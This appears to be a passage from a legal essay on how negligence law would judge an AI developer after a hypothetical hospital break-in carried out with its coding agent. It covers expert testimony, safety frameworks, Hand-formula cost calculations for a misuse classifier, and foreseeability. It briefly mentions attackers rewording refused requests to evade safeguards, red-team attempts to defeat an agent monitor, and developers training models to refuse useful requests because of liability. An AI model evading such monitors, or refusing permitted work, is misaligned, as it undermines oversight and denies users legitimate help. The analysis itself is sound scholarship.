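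A standard published after an accident is weak proof of what people knew before it. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), the Mississippi Supreme Court would not accept a 1975 standard as sufficient proof of what was widely known in 1974. Occasionally a legislature makes compliance more than just evidence of reasonable care. The Michigan statute in *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), for example, shielded makers of federally approved drugs from liability except in specified circumstances.

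The remaining question, and perhaps the most important in early AI cases, is whether the dispute is really about an expert's reliability.

### Getting an expert past the judge

Jurors can understand a gap under a safety guard once someone has measured it, but they will need much more help to understand a misuse classifier. The judge must first decide whether an expert on the subject may testify.

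In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs whether an expert may testify, and many states have similar rules. The expert needs relevant knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The testimony has to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods that the expert has reliably applied to the case. The side that offers the expert has to show that these requirements are met.

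In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told trial judges to screen expert testimony and suggested they consider whether the expert's method can be tested, how often it goes wrong, whether other specialists have reviewed it, and whether the field generally accepts it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the screening to engineers and other experts who aren't scientists, though judges have considerable freedom in choosing which factors to consider. Judges are supposed to examine the expert's method and leave the jury to choose between two experts whose methods are sound.

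Bhoodai's expert, Jeffrey Warren, was a mechanical engineer with no particular experience with bag machines. He measured the gap, tested it with a device shaped like a person's fingers, hand and arm, and compared the result with the ISO standard. The Georgia court allowed all six opinions that the manufacturer challenged. It repeatedly said the objections affected how much weight the jury should give Warren's testimony, not whether he could testify.

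A judge might be stricter today. Rule 702 changed in December 2023 and now states expressly that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. According to Reed Smith's *Georgia Gets on Board with FRE 702 for Expert Testimony*, the amendments were meant to end the habit of admitting all expert testimony and leaving the jury to evaluate it. Reed Smith is a law firm with an interest in that reading, because excluding experts is a key part of its practice. It also reports that seven of the 20 decisions in its annual review of the best and worst drug and device rulings involved expert exclusion.

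Warren's method is a good model for the hospital. An expert who runs the attacker's logged requests through a classifier like the rivals' can report how often the classifier fails, and the other side can repeat the test. An expert who only says that the developer "didn't take safety seriously" offers neither a failure rate nor a repeatable test. Many useful opinions fall in between. For example, an experienced tester may believe that another month of testing would have revealed that the agent would attack hospitals, but there is no accepted way to estimate what a test nobody ran would have found. A judge could decide that the gap between the data and the opinion is too large.

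If the judge excludes the hospital's only expert, the hospital may have no way to prove what a careful developer would have done, and it could lose before trial. A published standard helps prevent this by giving the expert a recognized method, but the expert still has to apply it. In *Jackson v. E-Z-GO* (2018), a federal court in Kentucky excluded testimony about warnings from an expert who had mentioned a safety standard but never applied it. Where no standard covers the product, courts sometimes accept a comparable one, as a Missouri federal court did in *Jaycox v. Terex* (2021). AI experts will often need that flexibility because they may have to borrow from cybersecurity or older software standards.

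The same screening applies to the developer's experts. An expert who wants to testify that classifiers do more harm than good also needs data, although the developer is much more likely to have it.

### What the AI documents can prove

The best-known American AI standard is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. It is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, published the same year, sets requirements for a company's AI management system, and an auditor can certify that a company meets them.

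Both describe how a company should identify risks, test for them, keep records and respond to problems, but neither covers whether a coding agent needs a classifier for hacking requests. The standard in *Bhoodai*, by contrast, specified a measurement in millimeters. The hospital's expert can still use these two to explain why a developer should at least have considered the risk of hacking. If the developer's files contain no such assessment, that is useful evidence, but the hospital still has to show that an assessment would have led to a safeguard that would have stopped the attack.

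The developer can use its certificate to show that it worked in an orderly way. The hospital would answer that the developer's process never dealt with the risk at issue. Hurwitz and Lu suggest a similar argument about a companion app aimed at young people, where the company may have had a governance process that never dealt with users harming themselves.

Kierans and colleagues make a stronger claim for these documents. They argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through tort law, because American courts look at reasonable practice and not just common practice. But the same reasoning would allow a court to reject a published standard as inadequate. For the NIST framework itself, they claim only "potential legal weight," which is close to Hurwitz and Lu's view. They also recommend six improvements to it, including guidance against the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable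 facts that researchers found in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. A plaintiff's expert could use that list to argue that a developer did too little even if it fully followed the current framework.

Test reports and system cards are more specific. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. It is good evidence of what the developer did and found. A rival's card can show that a test was possible by a particular date, but that doesn't establish that every developer should have run it. Hurwitz and Lu find that courts are more comfortable with documents that record tested engineering practice than with documents that look like advocacy, and a system card can have elements of both.

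System cards also leave things out. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that transparency about these models declined in 2025 after improving the year before. If a card does not mention a test, the company may not have run it or may have kept the result private. The hospital would have to use its power to demand documents to find out which.

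The last group is companies' own safety frameworks, which typically state which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists version 3.1 of it in *Published company policies*. Such a framework has an advantage over any outside standard because the developer can hardly object that it was written for other companies.

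### When a company breaks its own policy

Consumers Energy had two internal policies that mattered in *Saunders*. One required markers or lights on power lines over navigable water, and the other, adopted in 2013, called for a clearance of at least 40.8 feet over water like the Lost Channel. The engineer who had approved both testified that they did not apply to lines the company had already built, but neither policy contained that exception. The judge added that even if the engineer was right, a reasonable utility would have checked its old lines against its new rules. He counted the company's failure to consider doing so as evidence of breach.

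An AI company could have the same problem if it adopted a policy of screening for hacking requests but left an older model in service without the screen. The company could explain that upgrading the older model would cost too much or that few people used it. It would be in a worse position if nobody had thought about the older model.

As with outside standards, violating an internal policy is only some evidence of negligence, because companies are free to set stricter rules than the law requires. If a developer promises three weeks of outside testing and allows two, it has broken its promise, but two weeks may have been enough. Hurwitz and Lu note that a company's departure from its own practice can be evidence of negligence when it increases the risk. The hospital should therefore choose a broken rule that was relevant to the break-in. Such a rule is powerful evidence because it shows that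 the company considered the danger real and the precaution affordable before anyone was hurt.

### When a promise creates a duty

A plaintiff can also argue that a company's promise created a duty the company would not otherwise have had. The judge decides whether it did. The argument could matter in a state like California, where courts ordinarily impose no duty to protect people from a third party.

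The argument relies on the doctrine of voluntary undertaking, under which a person who takes on a task to protect someone else may have to perform it carefully, even if they were free not to start. Courts typically require proof that somebody relied on the undertaking or that it increased the risk, so announcing a good intention is not enough. In the *Syngenta* corn litigation (2017), a federal court in Kansas refused to find that a company's alleged undertaking to follow an industry policy created a duty. The plaintiffs claimed only financial losses, which made their argument harder.

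The hospital would probably fail this test. Nobody there is likely to have read the developer's safety framework before the attack, let alone relied on it. The broken promise also left the hospital no worse off than if the developer had promised nothing. The hospital's argument would be much stronger if a cloud provider had switched off its own filter because the developer had promised to screen requests. The hospital would then have lost protection it used to have.

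### Whether liability discourages ambitious policies

If a company's failure to follow its own policy is evidence of negligence, a cautious lawyer may advise the company to promise less. Och (2026), a litigator at the law firm Hogan Lovells, warns in *Negligence & AI* that plaintiffs may treat aspirational language about best practices as a duty that the company imposed on itself and then failed to meet. Och still advises companies to have policies, but to make them realistic, match them to the level of risk and be able to show that they carried them out.

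That change would be healthy if it only removed empty promises, but a company can also avoid breaking a promise by making it vague. A violation is easy to see when a developer has promised not to release any model that scores above a stated level on a hacking test, and hard to establish when it has promised only to take appropriate measures. The legal rule therefore gives companies a reason to prefer vague promises, which are worse evidence for a court and less useful to the companies' own engineers.

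The Michigan court's response to this worry, quoted from an earlier decision, was that a rational company is far more concerned with "actually preventing accidents than with gaming future negligence actions." This reasoning is convincing for a utility's construction manual, because crews need precise instructions and a vague manual would cause accidents that the utility has to pay for. It is less convincing for a framework that a company publishes partly to reassure outsiders. The company can give its engineers precise rules and the public a general statement, although a plaintiff may obtain the internal rules once a lawsuit begins.

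Och gives advice but does not show that any company has weakened its policy for this reason. Companies also have reasons to make strong promises, since customers and employees may want them. Newer statutes, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also limit the largest developers' ability to avoid the problem by publishing nothing.

### What frontier developers do in late 2026

Public information shows more clearly what AI companies intend than what they do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the companies' published frameworks. The frameworks share plans to test models during training, before deployment and after deployment, to have people inside and outside the company check that it follows the policy, and to update the policy periodically. Courts should notice that METR describes the oversight and the updates as "intentions." METR also finds substantial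 differences. NVIDIA and Cohere emphasize risks in particular fields instead of focusing only on catastrophes, while xAI and Magic, unlike most of the others, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

The broadest independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and its panel of reviewers graded nine developers. Anthropic came first with only a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades for individual areas varied widely:

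| Area | Highest grade | Middle grade | Lowest grade | Developers graded F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D- | 0 of 9 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D | F | 2 of 9 |
| Governance and accountability | B | D- | F | 4 of 9 |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | 6 of 9 |

These grades are good evidence that the nine companies take different levels of care. Because each grade combines several indicators, it is poor evidence about any one safeguard. A jury could not tell from a D for safety frameworks, for example, whether the company screens hacking requests. A defense lawyer would also point out that the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said in a statement accompanying the results that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff."

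AI developers adopt some safeguards more consistently than others. Safety training is the closest to universal, since a model makes a poor assistant without it, but companies differ in what they train their models to refuse. Testing before release is common among companies with published frameworks, but its depth varies. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so at least five large companies have tried some form of outside assessment, though the pilots do not show that they do so for every model.

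The use of classifiers, monitoring and staged release varies more between companies. Anthropic is the best-documented case. Besides the Fable classifier and the release it delayed in April, it has an internal system for monitoring AI agents, which METR has tested by trying to defeat it. DeepSeek and Mistral often publish their models' weights, and then cannot control whether people who run those models keep these protections in place.

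According to Axios, the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts." Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026.

Had the four companies kept their commitments, a plaintiff arguing that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent could have told the jury that the industry's leaders regarded stopping as a reasonable precaution. A plaintiff can still show the jury the old policies, which are evidence that the companies once thought a pause was feasible. The companies can answer that they made those promises before they had to carry them out, and that one company's pause achieves little if its rivals continue. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, however, they cannot lower the legal standard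 just by abandoning their commitments together.

### Which practices a plaintiff could prove as custom

On the public evidence, a plaintiff could probably prove that leading developers train their models to refuse some dangerous requests, test them for dangerous abilities before release, and have written safety frameworks. The case would be stronger if the court defined the trade as only large companies that keep their models on their own servers, because that would exclude some of the lowest-graded developers.

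The hospital's opponent has probably done all three, and a custom this general helps plaintiffs mainly against an outlier, such as a company that released a powerful agent with no testing for hacking at all. Against any other company, the parties would argue about how much testing was enough, and the published frameworks differ too much to settle that.

It is not yet possible to prove that outside testing of every release is customary, though the pilots show that it is feasible. Reporting results on responsible-AI benchmarks is not customary either, since Stanford's survey found that it is rare. Pausing development at a danger threshold was at most something companies customarily promised to do, and four of the companies that promised it have since backed away from that commitment.

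The public record also does not establish a custom of screening coding agents for hacking requests. Anthropic's classifiers show only that the precaution was available. The hospital would need subpoenas and testimony from other companies' engineers to show that three out of five comparable companies use such a classifier, and how strictly they set it. The companies would have good reason to resist, because details of how a classifier works would also help people get around it.

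## Weighing the cost of an unproven safeguard against the risk

Even if the hospital uses subpoenas to prove that three of five comparable companies screen for hacking requests, the jury still has to decide whether those three were right to do so. The hospital will argue that the classifier was worth its cost. Lawyers and economists usually make that argument with a formula from another Learned Hand opinion about barges, written fifteen years after *The T.J. Hooper*.

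### A barge with nobody aboard

On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied up outside it. A tug, the *Carroll*, came to fetch a barge from the next pier. Two men from the tug went aboard, checked the lines that held the barges and adjusted them until they were satisfied. The tug had backed only about seventy-five feet away when the lines gave way, and the wind and tide carried all six barges down the river. The *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it dumped its flour and sank. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had left at five o'clock the previous afternoon.

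In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (2d Cir. 1947), two men had been careless with a barge's mooring lines. The barge's owner wanted full compensation, and the other side argued that the owner should bear part of the loss because its bargee, the barge's attendant, was away. Judge Learned Hand reviewed the earlier decisions on absent bargees and found no general rule. He thought none was possible because an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the injury if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Under his formula, the owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

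Hand put no numbers into this formula. He observed that the danger is greater in a storm, or in a crowded harbor where tugs are constantly moving barges about. But he also said that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison," and that the bargee has to go ashore sometimes. This bargee had been away for twenty-one hours and had made up a story to explain it. Hand held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, and suggested that custom might decide that question. Although he had earlier refused to let tug owners set their own standard, he was evidently still willing to defer to a trade on some points.

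He also separated the collision damage from the sinking damage. A bargee could not have prevented the collision, because the men from the tug would have ignored any protest about the lines, but he could have called for help and saved the barge from sinking. The owner could therefore recover all of its collision damages but only two-thirds of its sinking damages.

### Comparing a precaution with the harm it prevents

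Taken literally, Hand's formula compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss, as if the precaution would eliminate the danger. Few precautions do. Lawyers and economists therefore use a marginal version, which Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, explains as comparing the cost of a precaution with the amount by which it reduces expected harm. If e is the share of the expected harm that the precaution prevents, leaving it out is negligent when

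B < e × P × L.

In a case about an AI safeguard, e may be the most disputed number, whereas there is little dispute about it for a radio or a guard over a ladder hole.

Section 3 of the Third Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists the same factors without the algebra. A person is negligent if they do not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances. The "primary factors" are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions "to eliminate or reduce the risk." The words "or reduce" fit the marginal version. But "primary" leaves room for other considerations, and the section does not require courts to multiply likelihood by severity.

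### Putting a price on the classifier

Assume that without a classifier there is a 5% chance each year that someone will use the coding agent for a break-in that costs its victims $40 million. The expected harm is $2 million a year, although in most years there will be no such break-in. The classifier costs $800,000 a year, made up of $300,000 for engineers and computing and $500,000 in legitimate work that it blocks.

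Under the literal formula the developer loses, because the classifier's $800,000 cost is less than the $2 million expected harm. Under the marginal version, the classifier is worth its cost only if it prevents at least 40% of that harm. Now suppose experts have narrowed its effectiveness to two equally likely possibilities, 10% and 60%.

| | Prevents 10% | Prevents 60% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
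| Harm prevented per year | $200,000 | $1,200,000 | $700,000 |
| Cost per year | $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Net benefit | –$600,000 | $400,000 | –$100,000 |

The expected saving of $700,000 is less than the cost, so a developer that knows only this much can reasonably leave the classifier out, even if someone later discovers that it would have prevented 60% of the harm.

### The test that nobody ran

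The developer may have been able to learn which figure was right by spending, say, $50,000 to run the classifier on old requests and pay testers to try to get around it. If the figure was 10%, the developer would have gone without the classifier and lost only the cost of the test. If it was 60%, the developer would have installed the classifier, for a net benefit of $400,000 before the cost of the test. An even chance of that benefit is worth $200,000, so the test had an expected net value of $150,000. It was therefore unreasonable to skip the test, even though it was reasonable to omit the classifier.

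Even a test that gave the right answer only 80% of the time would be worth $50,000 more than it cost, and one that was right 70% of the time would break even. But a test has no value under the formula if no result would change the decision. If the two possibilities had been 10% and 35%, the classifier would not have justified its cost either way, and the developer could have skipped the test and saved $50,000.

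This argument is stronger for the hospital than claiming that the classifier obviously worked. The hospital can concede that the experts were divided and argue that the developer failed to run an inexpensive test to settle the matter. Its own expert can then run that test for the trial. If the classifier stops only 10% of attacks, the claim would fail, because a careful developer with that result would not have installed it. If it stops 60%, the result would help the hospital on two points, since a careful developer would have installed the classifier and it would more likely than not have stopped an ordinary attack.

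A classifier that prevents 45% of the harm falls between those figures. It prevents $900,000 of harm a year at a cost of $800,000, so leaving it out is negligent. But a victim with no better evidence than the 45% fails the but-for test, so a developer could leave the classifier out every year without owing anyone damages.

### Probabilities without a track record

The 5% in this example is invented, and a court in a real case might not have a much better supported estimate. Two experts could easily disagree in good faith about whether the chance is 1% or 10% a year. At 1%, the expected harm would be $400,000, and an $800,000 classifier would not be worth buying even if it stopped every attack. At 10%, the expected harm would be $4 million, and the classifier would only have to prevent a fifth of it to justify its cost.

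When a harm is rare, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. An agent with a 5% annual chance of causing a major break-in has about a 60% chance of going ten years without one, and no agent stays on sale that long. Experts can instead look at how often customers ask for help with an attack, or how far the agent gets in a mock hospital network, but they then have to guess how these measures relate to real break-ins. Jurors will tend to overestimate how likely the break-in was because they know it happened.

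Some negligence claims hold up despite this uncertainty. If limiting which outside systems the agent can reach costs $20,000 a year, the limit is worth having even at a 1% chance of a break-in, provided it prevents more than 5% of the harm. The hospital's lawyers should therefore look for a precaution cheap enough to be justified at any plausible probability of a break-in. Hand could similarly conclude that tugs should carry a radio without knowing how often gales struck them off New Jersey.

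### Deaths and disasters

A break-in at a hospital can also kill patients, and weighing that risk requires putting a dollar value on their deaths. W. Kip Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, recommends using the value of a statistical life, which economists derive mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each receive an extra $910 a year for a one-in-10,000 risk of death, the group receives $9.1 million for the one death it can expect, which is the value the US Department of Transportation was using when Viscusi wrote. Compensation awards are usually much smaller because courts mean them to make up for what a family has lost, not to show how much prevention is worth.

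The dollar value placed on a death can decide the case. Suppose the break-in would also kill one patient on average. If the developer values that death at $800,000, roughly what a court might award in damages, the classifier's expected saving rises from $700,000 to $714,000, which is still less than its cost. At $9.1 million, the saving is about $859,000, which exceeds the cost, so leaving the classifier out becomes negligent.

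For the largest disasters, such as an epidemic that a model helped someone start, the formula gives almost no guidance. A one-in-100,000 annual chance of a $5 trillion loss is an expected loss of $50 million a year. A one-in-ten-million chance of the same loss is $500,000. Nobody has evidence that could tell these probabilities apart, yet a $10 million safeguard that removed the danger would be well worth buying in the first case and far too expensive in the second. (Nor could any developer pay such a judgment.)

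Jurors and judges both seem to handle unlikely but large losses poorly. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that almost 500 people eligible for jury service misapplied negligence rules in experiments, and that their errors were largest when a large loss was unlikely. State judges did better, but in *How Do Judges Think About Risk?*, Viscusi found that a sample of nearly 100 judges also made systematic errors about such losses.

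### Safeguards that overlap

The classifier's value also depends on what other safeguards the developer has. Suppose monitoring costs $700,000 a year and would by itself prevent half of the $2 million expected harm, while the classifier costs $800,000 and would by itself prevent 60%. Each is worth having alone. But with monitoring in place, only $1 million of expected harm remains, and the classifier would prevent $600,000 of it, which is less than the classifier costs. If the developer has the classifier first, monitoring would prevent only $400,000 of the remaining $800,000, which is also less than it costs. A careful developer would therefore have one or the other. A developer with neither is negligent, while a developer with monitoring alone has a good answer to a hospital that complains about the missing classifier.

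That arithmetic holds only if each safeguard catches the same share of attacks whether or not the other is present. If both mostly catch clumsy attacks, the second adds even less, and an expert who tests the classifier by itself will overstate what it would have added.

Other safeguards do little unless a developer combines them. Banning suspicious accounts achieves little if the customer can open another under a false name, and checking identities achieves little if the developer never bans anyone. The pair might pass the formula easily even if each safeguard would fail it alone. The hospital should then name the pair as the untaken precaution, because the developer can defeat each safeguard if the hospital argues them separately.

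### Costs and benefits to people outside the lawsuit

The $500,000 of blocked work in the example covers the loss to the developer's customers but not to the people those customers would have protected. Perry (2024) criticizes the usual version of the formula for leaving such people out. In Perry's example, a bus driver could slow down at a cost of $50 and reduce the risk to pedestrians by $500. Under the usual formula, a driver who doesn't slow down is negligent. But if the passengers are medical practitioners on their way to a hospital, the delay also deprives patients of care worth $480. Slowing down then costs $530 in total, more than the $500 benefit, so a court that overlooks the patients will encourage drivers to slow down when they shouldn't.

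A misuse classifier could easily be a case like this. If blocking security professionals exposes other companies' systems to another $500,000 of expected harm, the classifier's full cost is $1.3 million a year. To justify that cost, it would have to prevent 65% of the expected harm from misuse. Even the better of the two possible classifiers would not do that, so the $50,000 test would no longer be worth running. The developer would need evidence of the added harm, and the companies that could supply it are not parties to the case.

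Ramakrishnan makes a broader argument about outside benefits, mainly against strict liability. A developer cannot charge for all the good its model does, so if it must pay for all the harm, it will hold back capabilities that are useful on balance. Suppose a user requests code that has both defensive and criminal uses. The developer earns $1 for answering, people whose systems the user protects gain $10 without paying, and the expected harm to others is $4. Answering does more good than harm, but under strict liability the developer loses $3 on average each time, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence it can answer, provided that courts count the $10 benefit to others.

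One reply is that a business should close if it cannot pay for the damage it does. Ramakrishnan answers that liability also affects what a company offers while it stays in business. A developer might avoid consumer chatbots and sell to companies instead, or train its model not to answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. He adds that liability has probably driven some highly beneficial vaccines off the market.

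Weil and Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, have a different reply, which Ramakrishnan quotes. Shavell accepts that activities can have outside benefits but argues that strict liability combined with subsidies is "the right response in principple." He thinks this combination is better than negligence at controlling how much of an activity people undertake. Weil would make developers pay for the harm they cause and have the government direct grants, tax credits and prizes to the forms of AI development that produce the benefits.

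Ramakrishnan objects that a subsidy has to be tied to the particular decision. A developer with a $100 million grant still saves $3 by refusing the request for code. A payment of more than $3 for each useful answer would change its decision, but the government would have to know which answers were useful. He doubts that any legislature will create such a scheme soon or that an agency could run it well.

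This is a strong answer to general grants, but it exposes a weakness in the case for negligence. Jurors must also judge whether answering was useful, and they do so with an injured plaintiff in front of them. Their job is easier than a subsidy agency's in one respect, because they judge only the decisions that end in lawsuits. But if they ignore the $10, the developer has the same reason to refuse as under strict liability. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that mistaken verdicts and legal costs can discourage useful capabilities under negligence too. His argument therefore depends on judges and juries giving weight to people outside the case, and courts hardly ever instruct juries to do that.

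### Whether jurors use the formula

Juries rarely hear about the Hand formula. Kelley and Wendt (2002), in *What Judges Tell Juries about Negligence*, surveyed standard jury instructions across the United States and found only one, in Louisiana, that mentioned weighing risks against benefits, and it made the weighing optional. Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, reports that jury instructions typically leave reasonable care undefined, while appellate opinions and the Restatement typically explain it in terms of costs and benefits.

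The formula still matters to the hospital's case because a judge deciding whether any reasonable jury could find a breach may consider costs and benefits. Grady regards cost-benefit analysis as the main constraint on what juries can do. Lawyers on both sides can also argue about costs and benefits without stating the formula, though jurors are free to reject the argument.

Some scholars deny that the formula describes negligence law. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, found that Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, never used it to decide whether someone was negligent, and essentially abandoned it in the last. Wright credits its later fame to Richard Posner's academic writing. *Carroll Towing* partly supports Wright's account of how Hand used the test, since Hand concluded that the bargee's presence was "a fair requirement"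 without calculating anything. But he also discussed how the crowded harbor raised the danger and what staying aboard would demand of the bargee. That discussion counts as using the formula only if the formula can be used without numbers.

Wright and other scholars who draw on Kant hold that people are free and equal, and that nobody may impose a significant risk on others without their consent just because avoiding it would be expensive. The strictest of them would ignore B altogether. The hospital would then need to prove only that the coding agent exposed it to a significant risk, and the developer could not defend itself by pointing to the $500,000 of blocked work. The court would avoid the calculation but would still have to decide whether the risk was significant, which is not obvious for a 5% annual chance spread over thousands of possible victims.

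In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, Jaeger (2025) tested which account better describes ordinary people's judgments. Across five experiments, 1,046 participants read simple negligence cases that gave B, P and L in plain language. They judged defendants more harshly when B was less than PL, as the formula predicts. But a higher risk, and especially a higher probability, also made them harsher whether or not the precaution was worth its cost. This happened even when Jaeger told them whether a cost-benefit analysis supported the precaution.

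If real jurors reason the same way, two developers with the same expected harm may get different verdicts. A 5% chance of losing $40 million and a 0.05% chance of losing $4 billion both amount to an expected loss of $2 million, but jurors would probably find the first more unreasonable. They might then be too lenient about the rare disasters that worry AI researchers most. However, Jaeger's participants were given the correct figures, while jurors in an AI case would first have to choose between the experts' guesses.

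*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* (Atiq, 2026) would keep the formula but change how courts compare costs and harms. Its main example is the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose design left it prone to deadly explosions. Ford argued that an $11 safety feature would cost $137 million across all its cars and prevent only $49.5 million of harm, but the jury still found against the company. Atiq thinks the mistake was to compare totals without first comparing individuals. Each buyer would have paid $11, while the people most at risk faced burning to death. Atiq would have courts first compare the largest burden on any one person with the largest expected loss to any one person, and consider totals only if the two are roughly comparable.

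For the classifier, this comparison depends on who bears the cost. If 8,000 customers split the $800,000 evenly, each bears $100. If 1,000 hospitals share the risk equally, the classifier saves each an average of $700 a year. An even split therefore favors the hospitals, even though the total cost exceeds the total savings. But unlike an $11 price increase, the classifier's burden does not fall evenly on customers. A small security firm might lose $50,000 of work because the agent keeps refusing its requests, which would give that firm the largest stake of anyone.

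### Punishing the calculation

A developer that had worked all this out in advance would have written it down, and the hospital's lawyers could show the document to the jury. Viscusi suspected that jurors would punish a company for making the calculation, even if it was sound, and tested this in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) with 489 people eligible for jury service.

Each participant read one version of a story about a car with a dangerous electrical system. In the main versions, the company had rejected a safer design that would have cost $400 per vehicle, or $40 million in total, and prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per life. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since changed the design. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then decided whether to award any and how much. Viscusi later ran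 two more versions with 206 other people.

| What the company had done | Favored punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, like the court award | No change | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the federal regulator did | No reduction | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
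| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The third row is the most surprising. The median award nearly tripled, even though the company valued lives almost four times as highly as in the second row and used the government's own method. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring. Jurors who want to send a message have to exceed the company's price for a life, so a higher price leads to a higher award.

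These experiments measured punishment, not whether the company had been negligent. Most participants also wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis. They decided alone from a short description, without deliberating as a real jury would. In the follow-up, about a hundred people read each version, so the drop from 85% to 76% could be chance. In a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun considers the basic finding unsurprising after the controversy over Ford's $11 saving.

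Viscusi's real cases allow a less worrying reading. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after six people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. An internal memo had put the expected loss from fatal fuel fires at $2.40 or less per vehicle, while moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. But GM had used a value of about $200,000 per life. Viscusi calculates that with the $7 million economists favored around the time of the trial, the safety benefit was $77 per vehicle, far more than the cost of moving the tank. The jurors did not reach their enormous award by any such calculation, but they were right that GM had put too low a value on life.

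An AI developer's analysis should count harm to strangers at full value. It will look better if the company also has records of other safeguards it adopted because of similar tests. The $50,000 test is also easier to defend than a memo that only multiplies P by L, because the test is meant to find out whether the classifier protects people.

Viscusi does not think good explanations are enough, so he proposes a safe harbor for analyses that follow federal methods and use the government's value of life. A company could show the jury that a safety feature had failed a sound cost-benefit test, but the plaintiff could not introduce the analysis separately. Car companies can base such an analysis on crash data and the official value of life. An AI developer deciding whether to use a classifier could use the same value, but would still have to estimate how often its agent will help someone break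 into a hospital, and no federal agency publishes that figure.

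## What the developer knew or should have found out

Under negligence law, the jury in the hospital's case must judge the developer's decision about whether to spend $800,000 a year on a classifier by the information the developer had, or should have obtained, at the time. The jury knows that the break-in happened, but the developer had only an estimate of the risk when it was deciding.

The usual authority is an English case, *Roe v. Minister of Health* (1954). On the same day in October 1947, Cecil Roe and Albert Woolley each had a spinal anesthetic for a minor operation at a hospital in Chesterfield, and both became paralyzed from the waist down. The anesthetic came in sealed glass ampoules, which the hospital stored in phenol, a disinfectant. The court found that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Anesthetists did not generally know of this danger until a textbook described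 it in 1951. The Court of Appeal held that nobody had been negligent. Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," but he accepted that the same practice would be negligent by 1954.

### Foreseeability, feasibility and notice

In *Roe*, Denning observed that anesthetists who had foreseen the cracks would have dyed the phenol deep blue so that any leak would show. This simple precaution was therefore feasible in 1947, but the harm was not foreseeable, and the hospital had no notice of the danger, meaning no information that should have alerted it.

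An AI developer may be in the opposite position. Everyone in the field expects attackers to reword requests that a model refuses, and the developer's own logs may record such attempts, but no known safeguard reliably stops them. The hospital can then easily prove foreseeability and notice, but feasibility is hard to prove unless it argues that the developer should have withheld the agent.

In law, the state of the art is what was known and technically feasible when the defendant acted. It can be ahead of custom, because a precaution may be feasible before it is common. In *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey*, a 1980 Texas products liability case, a man fell from his bass boat in 1973 and its propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch to stop the motor when the driver fell out. But the dealer had sold the boat in 1971, and the inventor of one such switch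 did not start work on it until late 1972. The Texas Supreme Court let the jury consider this as evidence of what had been feasible. A dissenting judge thought the switch was so simple that its absence from the market showed only what was customary in the trade, not what was feasible.

The same dispute could arise over AI safeguards that combine existing parts. Suppose nobody sold a monitor for coding agents in March, but any developer could have built one by having a second model read the agent's logs. The developer would argue that the monitor did not exist, and the hospital would reply that nobody had bothered to build it.

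### What a specialist has to find out

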